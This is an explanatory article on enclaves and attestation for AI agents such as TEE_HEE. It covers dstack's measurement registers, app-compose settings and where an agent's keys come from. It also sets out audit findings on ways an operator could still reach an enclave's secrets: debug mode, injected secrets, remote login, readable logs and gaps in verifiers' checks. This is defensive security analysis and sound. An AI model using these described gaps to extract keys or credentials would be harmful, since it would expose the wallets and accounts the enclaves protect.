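# Deployment settings that leave an enclave's secrets within its operator's reach

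## Enclaves, attestation and where an agent's secrets are kept

An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory is isolated by the hardware, so that normally not even the operating system or an administrator can read it. Engineers developed enclaves largely so that companies could process sensitive data on rented servers. Some developers now use them for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through online accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account's password or a wallet's private key can act in the agent's name. An enclave can keep these secrets from everyone, including the people who launched the agent, and the processor can sign a statement that lets outsiders learn what is running inside. Even while the hardware signs valid statements, a few ordinary settings defeat this protection: a debug mode, secrets supplied from outside,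 remote login, and logs that other people can read.

### Why an agent would hold its own keys

The agent TEE_HEE is a clear example of why developers keep an agent's secrets in an enclave. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the usual industry term for an enclave.) Staff of the AI company Nous Research built it with people from Teleport and Flashbots. It posted on X, formerly Twitter, and had a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain. On earlier popular agent accounts, such as truth_terminal, a person relayed the model's posts or managed the password, so followers could not tell which posts came from the model. Even if an honest developer promised to forget the password, nobody could check that they had.

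So the agent has to show that nobody else has the password, which is much harder than showing that the agent has it. This is simpler for the wallet, because a program inside the enclave generates the private key and never sends it out, and on Ethereum whoever controls the key controls the money. The X account took more work because people had created it.

An agent that has sole possession of its keys can still depend on others. TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the enclave, behind a service called OpenRouter, and TEE_HEE's developers acknowledged that they simply trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

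### The deployer and the host

Two parties have enough access to an agent to threaten its secrets. The deployer is the person or team that configures, launches and updates the agent. The host, often a cloud company, runs the physical machine and the software that starts the enclave. "Operator" means either one where the difference does not matter. One person can be both, because anyone who owns a suitable server can use it to run dstack, the open-source framework on which TEE_HEE and several other agents run.

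A protection against the host may do nothing against the deployer, and vice versa. Encrypted memory stops a curious administrator at the host's data centre from reading a password, but a deployer who chose that password before launch already knows it. dstack can make every new version of an application wait for approval on a public blockchain, which restrains the deployer but not a host who has found a way into the memory.

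Phala develops dstack and rents out machines for it. Its *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* classes the cloud platform and the host machine as untrusted, and separately lists a "covert deployer" who secretly changes the application after launch. It has no entry for a deployer who changes nothing but remembers a password. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025), the paper that describes the framework, goes further in principle and counts both developers and administrators as potential adversaries. The host can always switch the machine off, and neither the paper nor the product offers much protection against that.

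### Four kinds of hardware

Intel SGX isolates a single process inside an ordinary operating system. Intel TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, from the host computer's software. AMD SEV-SNP does the same on AMD's server processors. AWS Nitro Enclaves run beside a rented Amazon server, and even the root user of that server cannot read the enclave's memory.

A whole virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM. Some engineers use "enclave" only for SGX, but a confidential VM is an enclave in the broader sense, and most of the agents at issue run in one. An SGX enclave may contain little more than the agent's own code, whereas a confidential VM contains an operating system, along with any login services and logging its builder left in.

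### What an attestation quote contains

Software inside the enclave can request an attestation quote from the processor. The quote is a hardware-signed record of what the machine loaded into the enclave and with what configuration. A verifier, which is an outside party or its software, checks the quote to decide whether to trust the enclave.

The signature ties the quote to a genuine processor. On TDX, the verifier follows a chain of certificates up to a root certificate that Intel publishes, and checks that Intel has revoked none of them. Bugs in the verification software can make these checks unreliable. In January 2026, the security researcher Rahul Saxena reported that dstack's verification library did not confirm the identity of the quoting enclave, the component that signs quotes, so a verifier might have accepted a quote from an unauthorised signer. Phala's *dstack Security Update*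 (2026) announced a fix and reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. A verifier who has the same files can compute the same hashes and compare them. A match shows that the enclave loaded those files, but not that the files are harmless or that the developer compiled them from the published source code. Zhou and colleagues point out that establishing this also requires someone to review the source and a way to trace the finished program back to it, for example by rebuilding it and getting an identical result.

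The quote also has flags that describe the enclave's configuration rather than its contents. In a TDX quote, these flags are in the `td_attributes` field, where one bit marks debug mode. A separate field gives the patch level of the hardware's security components.

Finally, the quote contains report data, 64 bytes that the application can fill with anything. A web server in an enclave can put a hash of its public key there, so that visitors know their encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), a review that Phala commissioned, explains that without this hash an attacker could copy a valid quote into a certificate for a different key, and clients would accept the new key as attested. A verifier can also send a random number and require it to appear in the report data, which rules out an old quote. TEE_HEE's program put the name of its X account in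 the report data and requested the quote immediately after resetting the account's password.

The signature shows only that software inside the enclave supplied those 64 bytes, and their meaning depends on that software. A quote containing TEE_HEE's account name is evidence of sole control only to someone who has matched the measurements to the published code and checked in that code that the quote comes after the password change.

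### How dstack starts, and what each register records

dstack takes ordinary Docker containers, the standard packages in which developers ship server software, and runs them in a confidential VM. It is now a project of the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. The dstack project describes four main components. The VMM (virtual machine manager) runs on the host and starts the virtual machines. A guest agent inside each machine obtains quotes and keys for the containers. The KMS, or key management service, runs in an enclave of its own and releases keys to applications that pass its checks. A gateway routes traffic from the internet.

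On TDX, each confidential VM has five registers for measurements. The first, MRTD, cannot change after launch. The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software can only extend them, which means that the hardware hashes the old value together with the new entry and keeps the result:

new value = SHA384(old value ‖ SHA384(event))

The double bar means that the two strings are joined end to end. Software cannot remove an entry, and the final value depends on every entry and their order. A log of the events comes with the quote, so a verifier can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the signed value.

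The boot begins on the host, where the VMM passes the new virtual machine its firmware, a Linux kernel, a small temporary filesystem, the main (root) filesystem and a line of kernel parameters. The host is untrusted, so none of these should be trusted until its hash matches. The TDX module, Intel's layer beneath the virtual machine, hashes the firmware into MRTD. The firmware then sets up the virtual hardware and records the number of processors, the memory size and the devices in RTMR0. It loads the kernel, whose hash goes into RTMR1.

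RTMR2 records the kernel parameters and the temporary filesystem, or initrd, from which the kernel starts. The parameters include the hash of the root filesystem, and a Linux feature called dm-verity checks the filesystem against that hash. RTMR2's value therefore depends on the whole operating system image, including every program in it. A development image, which includes remote login, produces a different value from the production image.

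Once the operating system is running, a set-up program copies the application's configuration files from a folder that the host shares with the machine. It writes identifiers for the application and this particular instance to RTMR3. It also records the identity of the key service there, so that nobody can swap in a different one unnoticed. The most important entry here is the compose hash, the SHA-256 hash of a configuration file named `app-compose.json`. The machine requests its keys only after recording this hash, so the key service can examine the configuration before releasing anything.

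This layout follows Phala's *Verify the Platform*, but zkSecurity places the initrd in RTMR1, and Phala gives a different arrangement for machines on Google Cloud, with the kernel in RTMR0. AMD's hardware has no such registers. Lit Protocol, which runs dstack on SEV-SNP, describes a single launch measurement that covers the firmware, kernel, initrd, kernel parameters and processor count. Another field, HOST_DATA, stays fixed for the life of the machine, and dstack fills it with the hash of a document that names the application, its compose hash and its key provider.

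### The app-compose file

The app-compose file is where a deployer makes most of the choices that decide who can reach a secret. It has more than a dozen fields, and these five matter most:

| Field | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `docker_compose_file` | The full text of the Docker configuration: which containers run, which ports they open, which folders and variables they receive |
| `allowed_envs` | The names of the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that the enclave accepts from outside |
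| `public_logs` | Whether the containers' output is publicly visible |
| `public_tcbinfo` | Whether the measurements and related information are public |
| `pre_launch_script` | A script that runs with full privileges inside the machine before the containers start |

The quote contains only the hash of this file, so a verifier needs the file itself to find out whether `public_logs` is on, and checks it against the compose hash to confirm that the deployer has shown the real one. The `public_tcbinfo` setting also matters here, because Phala's cloud service returns quotes and event logs only for running applications whose deployers opted in to publishing that information. *shade-attestation 0.2.0*, a library for checking dstack quotes, includes the log setting, the allowed variables and the pre-launch script in its model of the file, but drops a few other fields as having no security implication.

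The compose hash covers the text of the compose file but not everything the text refers to. If a deployer names a container image by a movable label such as "latest", whoever controls the image registry can put different software behind the label without changing the hash. zkSecurity rated this a medium-severity problem and recommended that dstack reject any image not named by its own hash. Phala agreed to state in its documentation that images must be named this way for production use. The auditors also found that RTMR3 did not cover two configuration files, `.sys-config.json` and `.user-config`. Phala explained why it considered measuring them unnecessary. The compose hash also doesn't cover the values of environment variables, since the file contains only their names.

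### Three origins of a secret

An enclave can hold a secret perfectly well that somebody else also has. What matters is where the secret came from.

A secret is safest when it is generated inside the enclave. A program there makes a key from random numbers, and nobody outside sees it unless the code sends it out. TEE_HEE's wallet key is an example. To prove where the key came from, the application puts the matching public key into the report data of a quote, and the verifier reads the measured code to check that it generates the key and keeps it inside the enclave. A host who could influence the random numbers might guess the key. dstack therefore sets its kernel parameters to accept random numbers from the processor's own instruction and reject those from the bootloader.

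A second possibility is that a key service derives the secret. dstack's KMS computes each application's keys by combining its root keys with the application's identifier. A dstack application can therefore move to another machine and receive the same keys there, whereas SGX's built-in scheme ties encrypted data to one physical chip. But the KMS has access to the keys it computes, and Phala says that a malicious KMS could leak every key an application uses. A verifier who relies on derived keys therefore has to verify the KMS too, using the KMS's own quote and measurements. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that splits the root key among several machines, so that an attacker would have to compromise a set number of them. However, Phala's threat model still describes the root key as a single point of trust and lists distributed generation among future plans.

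Derived keys have another weak point. By default, the application's identifier comes from the hash of its first app-compose file and doesn't change with later updates, so a new version gets the old version's keys if the KMS accepts it. Normally in dstack, a blockchain contract lists the compose hashes that the KMS may accept. zkSecurity found that the KMS in the project's test set-up had no such policy and released the original keys whatever the compose hash. A malicious host could therefore add a pre-launch script, even though this changes the compose hash, then restart the machine and have the script send out the secrets.

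The last way for an enclave to get a secret is for someone to supply it from outside, as happens with most ordinary software. Such an injected secret might be the password of an existing account or the key that an AI company issues to a paying customer. dstack encrypts these secrets before they reach the host, but this doesn't hide them from the deployer who typed them in.

An enclave can sometimes replace an injected secret with one it generates itself. TEE_HEE got its X account this way. The program asked its developers for the password to an email account, checked that the account had no recovery options, and changed the password to one it generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, moved the X account to the new mailbox, deleted any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all open sessions. Each step removed a way for someone who knew the old password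 to regain access. Whether this method works depends on the service. A customer who pays for a model provider's key, for example, can usually log in and issue another, however carefully the enclave guards the first.

### Four ways to reach a secret

An operator may already know an enclave's secret because they supplied it, or can get it by reading the enclave's memory, logging in to the machine, or reading the machine's logs. None of these requires breaking the hardware or shipping new code after launch, which would produce a new compose hash.

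Memory reading, prior knowledge and privileged logins can all expose an enclave's secrets, but they differ in who can use them and which secrets they expose. Where debug mode permits reading the enclave's memory, it is mainly the host that can do so, because it controls the software around the enclave. This exposes keys generated inside the enclave as well as passwords supplied from outside. The deployer may already know the secrets that were injected, but not those generated inside. A development image can provide a login with full privileges, which exposes both kinds of secret to anyone who has the credentials and can reach the port.

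Logs expose only what the software prints, which may be nothing or may include a secret, such as an access token in an error message. TEE_HEE's developers described its virtual machine as having no root login, no SSH server for remote login, and no way for an administrator to inspect it. But they deliberately wrote the program to print the account credentials to the debug log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator could use them to take the account back.

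## Three views of what an attestation shows about operator access

Practitioners disagree about how much operator access an outsider can detect from an attestation. Some developers hold that dangerous settings show up in the measurements, so anyone who compares the quote with the published code and configuration will find them. Security auditors have shown that an operator can have access even when the quote is valid, because the hardware doesn't measure some inputs and verifiers skip some checks. Engineers who run these systems add that operator access is legitimate for debugging or recovery if the operator declares it and keeps it separate from production secrets.

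### Dangerous settings leave a trace

Nous Research made this case for TEE_HEE. Anyone can download the agent's code, reproduce the measurement and compare it with the quote, so nobody has to take the developers' word that they have given up control. By this standard, an agent that cannot prove its independence through attestation is only "a very sophisticated puppet".

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the deployer's honesty. Remote login, public logs and debug mode all show up in the registers or flags in the quote. The deployer can't hide these settings from someone who has the right files to compare, and one diligent outsider can warn everyone else.

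dstack's design reduces the work involved. Zhou and colleagues require that its operating system have "no administrative backdoors", and they built it from scratch with little more than basic utilities, file system support and the software that runs containers. Because every application uses the same system, experts can review it once. Someone who wants to check a particular agent then needs to read only that agent's code.

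The fullest worked example is *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on the forum of Flashbots, which builds trading infrastructure for Ethereum. It treats developers and administrators as possible adversaries and explains how a user could confirm that a cryptographic key originated inside an enclave. The user starts with a public blockchain contract that records the hashes of the key service's program and a quote from the first machine that ran it. The user checks the key service against these records, then compares the gateway's quote with its registered hash. The key service checks the application's quote in the same way before it issues a key. Finally, the application puts its public key in a fresh quote for the user to check.

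Rebuilding complex software to trace these hashes back to source code is difficult. dstack therefore offers the alternative of running the whole build inside an enclave from a precisely specified version of the source. A quote then ties the finished program to that version, so users don't have to repeat the build.

The walkthrough assumes that dstack's operating system, key service, gateway and contracts work correctly, and it leaves out attacks on the hardware. It also says that someone still has to audit the code. Most users will probably do none of this themselves, and those who reach an application through dstack's gateway delegate the checking to it. Even the TEE_HEE post, which urges readers to audit everything, has "TODO" where it should link to the container and virtual machine images, although it does link to the source code and a measurement.

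### A valid quote can coexist with operator access

Auditors don't dispute that the hardware reports its measurements accurately, but they worry about what the measurements or the verifier's checks leave out. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, an April 2026 blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits, says that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". If an enclave loads a file without recording its hash, the host can change the file without changing the attestation quote. If a check is missing, the quote may contain evidence of a problem that the verifier's software never examines.

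Much of the evidence comes from two 2025 audits. In one, zkSecurity examined parts of dstack. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, Trail of Bits' audit of Private Processing, which uses language models to summarise WhatsApp messages inside AMD confidential VMs. Private Processing is not an agent, but its designers faced the same problem because they wanted to keep the messages from Meta's own staff.

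| | zkSecurity on dstack | Hess and colleagues on Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Phala | Meta |
| Main review | 26 May to 13 June 2025 | 3 to 28 February 2025 |
| Effort | Two consultants | Six consultants, 12 engineer-weeks in total |
| Scope | Attestation and set-up code, guest agent, operating system images | Design, deployed infrastructure, WhatsApp client and server code, virtual machine images |
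| Main gaps in coverage | Key service, quote verification library | Physical attacks, AMD and NVIDIA firmware, planned log filtering |
| High-severity findings | 1 | 8 |
| Medium | 7 | 4 |
| Low | 4 | 4 |
| Informational | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 14 | 28 |

The totals are weak evidence of which system was safer, because the teams had different amounts of time and examined different things. More importantly, both teams found ways for a host or an insider to influence an enclave without invalidating its attestation. In WhatsApp's case, a Meta insider could have used an unmeasured configuration file to make the enclave load malicious code.

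Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and did not fix the other eight, which were of low or informational severity. Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could read user data during processing, and Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details. However, outsiders could not rebuild the service's virtual machine images from public source code, so they could not make the full comparison that Nous Research recommends.

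Phala's responses were more mixed. It changed the code or the build for six of the 14 findings and, for a seventh, planned to turn off container logs by default in production images. It answered the other seven with documentation, in one case together with plans for a technical fix. Three of those seven findings were about poor documentation, but the other four concerned how the software behaves. For those four, deployers have to read and follow the warnings, and verifiers have to check that they did.

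Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, describe how an operator can get confidential data when nobody checks which image a program is running on. Google had hired their firm, NCC Group, to examine Confidential Space, its service for running a single program in a confidential VM. The service has a locked-down production image and a debug image with remote login. In the set-up they tested, the program gets a token from Intel's attestation service, and Amazon's cloud releases the data if the token meets conditions that the program's author has written. The author can require the label "STABLE", which debug images never have. Without this condition, the machine's operator can run the same program on the debug image, log in, steal the token and use it to get the data. The reviewers found no major vulnerability in Confidential Space itself, but they listed no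 existing control against this mistake.

Such mistakes also occur outside large companies' products. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) examined the source code of 241 enclave projects for recurring insecure practices and warned that bad coding and configuration mistakes can undermine the hardware's guarantees.

Outsiders sometimes lack the material to make a comparison. *Vitra / TEEKit* (2025), which describes an open-source toolkit for enclaves, says that enclave applications are often closed source, or come with only a white paper and an audit. It adds that on the big cloud platforms, a user who checks a TDX or SEV-SNP application usually gets a statement from Microsoft, Google or Amazon that the enclave is properly configured, with no way to see how the company verified this. TEEKit's developers are promoting an alternative, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) similarly says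 that cloud customers often get assurances about the platform and the launch while seeing little of the code that runs.

### Access can be legitimate if the operator declares it

An enclave that nobody can enter is hard to repair when its software fails unexpectedly. Red Hat (2025) points out in a guide to debugging confidential containers that developers cannot reproduce some production faults elsewhere. The software's owner may then need to inspect it while it handles live data.

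One of the guide's solutions is to add a container with an SSH server that accepts only the owner's key. A policy inside the confidential VM lists the containers that may run and blocks attempts to add another key. The attestation covers this policy, so anyone who checks the attestation can see the login route. A more limited option is to have the software send redacted logs to an outside server without giving anyone a login.

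Other companies restrict debug access more strictly. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* reserves the debug image, on which the operator has full control of the machine, for testing with non-production data. Google Cloud advises developers to use it until they trust their code, then switch to the production image before they handle anything sensitive. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* documents a field that shows a verifier which image is running. Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging*, a guide to its Contrast product, calls debug access "inherently insecure" and tells users never to enable it on production workloads. A deployer has to make two separate changes to open a debug shell in Contrast, and the measurements show that the shell is enabled.

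Whether any of this suits an AI agent depends on whom the enclave is meant to exclude. Red Hat wants to keep out the cluster administrator and trusts the software's owner. For an agent like TEE_HEE, the owner is the deployer, whose access the agent's followers want to rule out. Declaring that access would be honest, but the agent could no longer claim sole control of its accounts.

Flashbots has tried to separate the two situations in time. *Searching in TDX* (Bakhtin, Erdmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an enclave for trading bots that work on confidential data about upcoming Ethereum blocks. The bot's owner can log in by SSH during maintenance, when no confidential data arrives. Flashbots cuts the connection before the data starts to arrive, and from then on the owner sees only logs delayed by two minutes. At first Flashbots enforced the delay and a firewall from outside the enclave,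 so the companies supplying the data had to trust Flashbots. Slides from a later talk by Moe Mahhouk of Flashbots show the firewall, the delayed logs and the switch between modes inside the confidential VM, where an attestation can cover them.

A two-minute delay works for trading data because the data soon loses its value, whereas a wallet key stays valuable as long as the wallet holds money. An operator who can log in even briefly while the key is in readable storage can copy it and use it much later. For an agent's keys, separation would require the enclave to generate them only after the operator's access has ended, or to destroy them before it begins. This is harder to guarantee when operators can switch their access on at any time. BuilderNet (2025), a network of enclaves that assemble Ethereum blocks, turns SSH off by default but lets operators turn it on through a management interface.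 Unless the enclave records each use of such a switch, a measurement of the operating system image will be the same whether SSH is on or off.

### Where the views part

These positions overlap. Declaring operator access helps an outsider only if the declaration appears in the attestation, and the auditors' usual remedy for an unmeasured input is to measure it. How much a verifier can establish in practice remains in dispute, and may differ for each way of reaching a secret.

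Debug mode is the simplest case because a verifier can see the flag, at least where the cloud company passes on the original quote. The open question is whether verifiers' software reads the flag and rejects an enclave in debug mode.

The published code can show a verifier that a program replaced an injected secret after receiving it, as TEE_HEE did with its passwords. But if a service doesn't allow the secret to be replaced, the verifier can't tell from the code who else knew it.

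A development image is the easiest login route to detect, because its measurement differs. A verifier may not be able to detect a login server in one of the agent's own containers, a console that the image's builders failed to remove, or an SSH service that someone turns on after launch.

The app-compose file shows whether the logs are public, but not what the agent will print to them. To find that out, a verifier has to read the code, including the parts that run only when something goes wrong. The verifier also has to work out who can read the output.

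## Debug mode: is it visible, and do verifiers check it?

Programs are hard to debug when developers can't read their memory, so every major enclave platform has a debug mode. Outsiders can see when it is on, but where they have to look depends on the platform. On SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the code's measurement is the same in either mode, so a verifier who compares only hashes can't tell whether debug mode is on.

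### How debug mode works on SGX

The processor keeps a control structure for each SGX enclave, with a DEBUG bit that is 1 for debug enclaves and 0 for production ones. According to *Enclave Code Debug and Profiling*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, software outside an enclave can read the enclave's memory with the EDBGRD instruction and change it with EDBGWR, but only if this bit is 1.

With write access, the host can alter a running agent as well as copy its secrets. The quote would still correctly report the code that the enclave loaded, but the host could have changed that code or its data afterward. The host could also replace the agent's public key with one of the host's own before the agent puts it into the report data.

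Leaving the DEBUG bit out of the measurement lets developers debug an SGX enclave without signing it again. They have to sign each enclave, and the signature covers the measurement. In a white paper on build settings, Intel adds that attestation reports look the same in both modes, which simplifies debugging.

The debug bit appears in the quote, in an attributes field separate from the measurement. The processor also uses the bit to derive keys. An SGX enclave can get a key from the processor and use it to encrypt data before storing it on disk, which is called sealing. A debug enclave's keys differ from those of a production enclave with the same code, so neither can decrypt data the other sealed. A host therefore cannot read a production agent's sealed secrets by restarting the agent in debug mode.

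### A verifier who compares only the hash

Suppose an agent's developers publish its source code and an SGX measurement that begins with 7c1e. The host starts the agent in production mode. The agent generates a wallet key, seals it to disk and puts the wallet's address in a quote.

The next day, the host stops the agent and restarts it from the same signed file with DEBUG set to 1. The agent now receives a different sealing key, so it can't open the old wallet. If its program responds by generating a new wallet, it does so in memory that the host can read, then requests a quote for the new address.

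| What a verifier can check | Production launch | Debug launch |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Measurement | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Report data | Address of the first wallet | Address of the second wallet |
| DEBUG bit | 0 | 1 |

A verifier who only checks the signature, recomputes the hash and reads the source code will accept the second quote. The code generates the key inside the enclave and never sends it out, but the host can still copy it from memory. Anyone who sends money to the new address is trusting the host. A verifier who also required the DEBUG bit to be 0 would have rejected the quote.

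Key separation protected the first wallet but not the second. It also doesn't protect a secret, such as an API key, that someone sends to the debug enclave after checking its quote.

Developers can also end up in debug mode by accident. Intel's SGX development kit has build profiles named Debug, Pre-release and Release, plus a Simulation mode with no hardware protection. The text of Intel's white paper describes Pre-release enclaves as launching in debug mode, but its tables list them as non-debug. When Intel wrote the paper, developers had to complete a licensing process before a Release enclave would launch, so those without a licence had only the other profiles. Anyone unsure which mode an enclave is in should check the attributes in a quote from that enclave instead of relying on the profile name.

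### The equivalents on other platforms

| Platform | Where a verifier sees debug mode | Value in production | Measurements in debug mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | DEBUG bit in the attributes | 0 | Unchanged |
| Intel TDX | First byte of `td_attributes` | 0 for the whole byte | Unchanged |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Bit 19 of the guest policy | 0 | Unchanged |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The measurements themselves | Real hashes | All zeros |
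| Google Confidential Space | `dbgstat` in the attestation token | `disabled-since-boot` | Same hash for the agent's container |

**Intel TDX.** The host's software chooses a confidential VM's attributes when it creates the VM. *Intel TDX Module ABI*, an overview of Intel's specification, describes these attributes as 64 bits in four groups. The first group, TUD ("TD Under Debug", where TD means trust domain), contains the DEBUG flag. While this flag is on, the host can access the VM's private memory and the state of its virtual processors through calls to Intel's TDX module, according to the documentation for QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual machines.

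A deployer who owns the server can make those calls, but one who rents a confidential VM from a cloud company normally can't. So followers of an agent have more reason to check this byte if the agent runs on its developers' own hardware.

**AMD SEV-SNP.** AMD puts the debug setting in the guest policy, an eight-byte value that the virtual machine's owner supplies at launch. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), nobody can change the policy during the machine's lifetime, and it stays in force if the machine migrates to another server. If the policy allows debugging, the host can have AMD's firmware decrypt any 4-kilobyte block of the machine's memory and write out the plaintext. An Ethereum private key is only 32 bytes, so one block may be enough to expose it. A companion command lets the host write to the machine's memory. If the policy forbids debugging,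 the firmware refuses both commands.

AMD's SEV-SNP firmware can also derive keys for a virtual machine, but unlike SGX, it doesn't automatically separate debug keys from production keys. The software inside the machine chooses whether to mix in the guest policy and, separately, the measurement. If it includes the measurement but leaves out the policy, a host could launch the same image with debugging allowed, let it derive the same key, and read that key from memory, provided that the other inputs also matched. Developers therefore have to know that they need to include the policy.

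**AWS Nitro Enclaves.** A hash comparison does catch debug mode on Nitro. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* says that an enclave started with the `--debug-mode` or `--attach-console` option has only zeros for every measurement in its attestation document. A developer can tell AWS's key management service to decrypt data only for an enclave with particular measurements, and a debug enclave won't match them.

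A developer can still make the mistake of entering zeros in an access policy to get a test working and forgetting to remove them. All debug enclaves have the same zeros, so the policy will accept them whatever program they run. Trail of Bits complained in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) that the platform lacked thorough documentation and mature tooling, which makes such mistakes more likely.

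Google Confidential Space's debug image, like a development image, allows remote login but leaves the hardware's debug flag off, so a verifier who checks only that flag will see nothing wrong. The verifier can detect the debug image from the `dbgstat` field in the attestation token, a signed summary that an attestation service issues after checking the hardware's evidence. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* gives the field's value as `enabled` for the debug image and `disabled-since-boot` for the production image. The `swname` field is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` for both, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

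The token can also describe an NVIDIA graphics processor, which matters if an agent runs its own language model on one. The GPU has a mode called DEVTOOLS that works like the fully protected mode but disables the security protections. The GPU processes all of the agent's prompts, which may contain private messages or passwords, so a verifier has to check the GPU's mode as well as the main processor's.

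Developers can overlook the GPU's attestation, as happened in WhatsApp's Private Processing. Trail of Bits' audit summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists a high-severity finding that the service's language models did not verify it. Meta fixed this at least in part.

### What verification software checks

Most outsiders rely on software to check the quote instead of reading the attributes by hand. The two audits from 2025 show that two such programs already rejected debug mode.

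Checking for debug mode is especially important for dstack because its key service derives keys from an application's identifier, which doesn't depend on the debug flag. If the service accepted quotes from both modes, a debug copy of an agent would get the production agent's keys. On SGX the processor prevents this, but dstack on TDX relies on software to reject the debug copy.

dstack validates TDX quotes with a library called `dcap-qvl`. zkSecurity found that the library tested only the lowest bit of the debug byte:

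`td_attributes[0] & 0x01 != 0`

The `&` operation keeps the lowest bit and discards the other seven. The library therefore rejected a quote with the byte 00000001, which means DEBUG is on, but let through one with 00000010. Intel's stricter specification for quote verification covers every flag in the group: "If any flag is non-zero, the TD should not be trusted".

The auditors rated the finding as medium severity, although nobody could exploit it at the time. Intel had defined only the lowest bit and reserved the other seven for future use, which a microcode update could introduce. If Intel had assigned one of them to a new kind of debugging, the old check would have accepted machines that used it. Phala fixed the problem by requiring the whole byte to be zero:

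`td_attributes[0] != 0`

For SGX quotes, the same library tests only one bit, 0x02. This is correct because other bits in the same byte have unrelated meanings, and a normal production enclave has some of them set. An SGX verifier that used the new TDX rule would reject every working enclave.

Trail of Bits' finding 9 on WhatsApp did not concern debug mode. Hess and colleagues record that the WhatsApp client already required DEBUG to be 0 when they reviewed it. The finding is easy to misread because, according to its title, the client "does not enforce all available AMD SEV-SNP Guest Policy protections". Debug mode is part of the guest policy, and the auditors' recommended settings include DEBUG = 0.

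The client had left five other settings in the policy unchecked:

| Setting | Risk if the client doesn't check it |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext hiding | The host can look for patterns in the encrypted memory |
| Power reporting (RAPL) | Power readings can leak information to the host |
| 256-bit memory encryption | The machine may use a weaker form of encryption |
| CXL devices | Memory attached through this interface may help an attacker tamper with the machine's memory |
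| Single socket | Some timing attacks may be easier on servers with two processors |

In the auditors' example, Meta engineers attach a CXL memory device to the server and use it to replay an old page of memory that contains the seed for the machine's random numbers. The machine then repeats a number that its encryption should use only once, which lets the engineers compromise the operating system. This attack requires physical access and considerable skill, whereas debug mode lets the host read memory with a documented command. Hess and colleagues rated the finding informational and its difficulty high.

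Meta only partly fixed the problem. It said its current kernel did not support the unchecked settings and that it was working with vendors to add them.

### Where people write the rules

Two programs are a small sample, and both had professional auditors. Verifiers are less certain to check for debug mode where each developer writes their own rules for accepting an enclave. Google documents the condition that excludes debug images on Confidential Space, but Pey and colleagues warned that some readers may not appreciate why it matters, and recommended that access policies always require it explicitly.

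SCONE, a system for running ordinary applications in SGX enclaves, rejects debug mode unless a policy's author adds it to the list of conditions that the policy tolerates. SCONE's *Security Bulletin* tells customers never to do so for production. Leaving debug mode out of the list by mistake does no harm, so the danger is that a developer adds it for testing and never removes it.

The bulletin also describes a kind of debugging that no hardware flag shows. Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, has a built-in debugger that lets a person inspect a program's internal state over a network port. A developer can turn it on with a start-up option, and some programs also turn it on when they receive a particular operating system signal. An SGX enclave running such a program could expose its secrets even with DEBUG set to 0. SCONE recommends protecting the start-up options, closing unneeded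 ports and disabling the signal. To rule this out, a verifier has to read the agent's code and configuration.

People who verify an agent by hand can also miss the hardware flag. Nous Research recommends that TEE_HEE's followers compare measurements, but on TDX this cannot reveal debug mode. Followers also need either software that rejects debug quotes, as `dcap-qvl` does, or to read `td_attributes` themselves.

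This weakens the view that dangerous settings always change the measurements, but only slightly, because a verifier can check the flag with one line of code.

### Safer and riskier product designs

Companies that sell enclave services decide how easily a customer can turn debug mode on, and what happens when the customer does.

Anjuna sells software that runs existing applications in SGX enclaves. Its configuration file has a setting called `is_production`, which defaults to "false" according to Anjuna's *Enclave debug and production modes*. A deployer who doesn't change the setting therefore gets an enclave whose memory a debugger can read and write. The application may still run normally, so the deployer may not notice the mistake. Anjuna tells customers to set `is_production` to "true" in the files they move to production. Until they do, keeping the enclave's secrets from its operator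 depends on verifiers checking the DEBUG bit.

Tinfoil, which hosts containers in enclaves, puts the check in its client software. A customer can launch a debug copy of a container, with remote login and logs, on a separate web domain from the production copy. Tinfoil says that debug copies do not pass attestation and that its SecureClient program refuses to connect to them, so the user doesn't have to know what a debug flag is. An ordinary web client doesn't check attestations, so someone who connects with one doesn't get this protection.

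Tinfoil also tries to keep test changes from reaching production. A developer can edit the debug copy's configuration while it runs, but the edits affect only that copy. To use them in production, the developer has to commit them to the project's repository, publish a release and switch to a production enclave with debug access disabled. These steps don't protect real passwords that the developer has already put into the debug copy, and Tinfoil warns customers never to put them there.

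Turnkey, a company that provides cryptocurrency wallet infrastructure, has the strictest rule of the three. It runs customers' applications in Nitro enclaves and gives each application a Quorum Key. A customer can allow debug mode only when creating the application, through an option whose name begins with "dangerous". Turnkey then permanently marks the application's Quorum Key as insecure, even if the customer never deploys it in debug mode. A second option, also labelled dangerous, starts an individual deployment in debug mode and captures its logs.

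Customers who want to debug have to create two applications with separate keys. They test in one and deploy the same image in the other once the program works. Turnkey offers no way to make a tainted key secure again.

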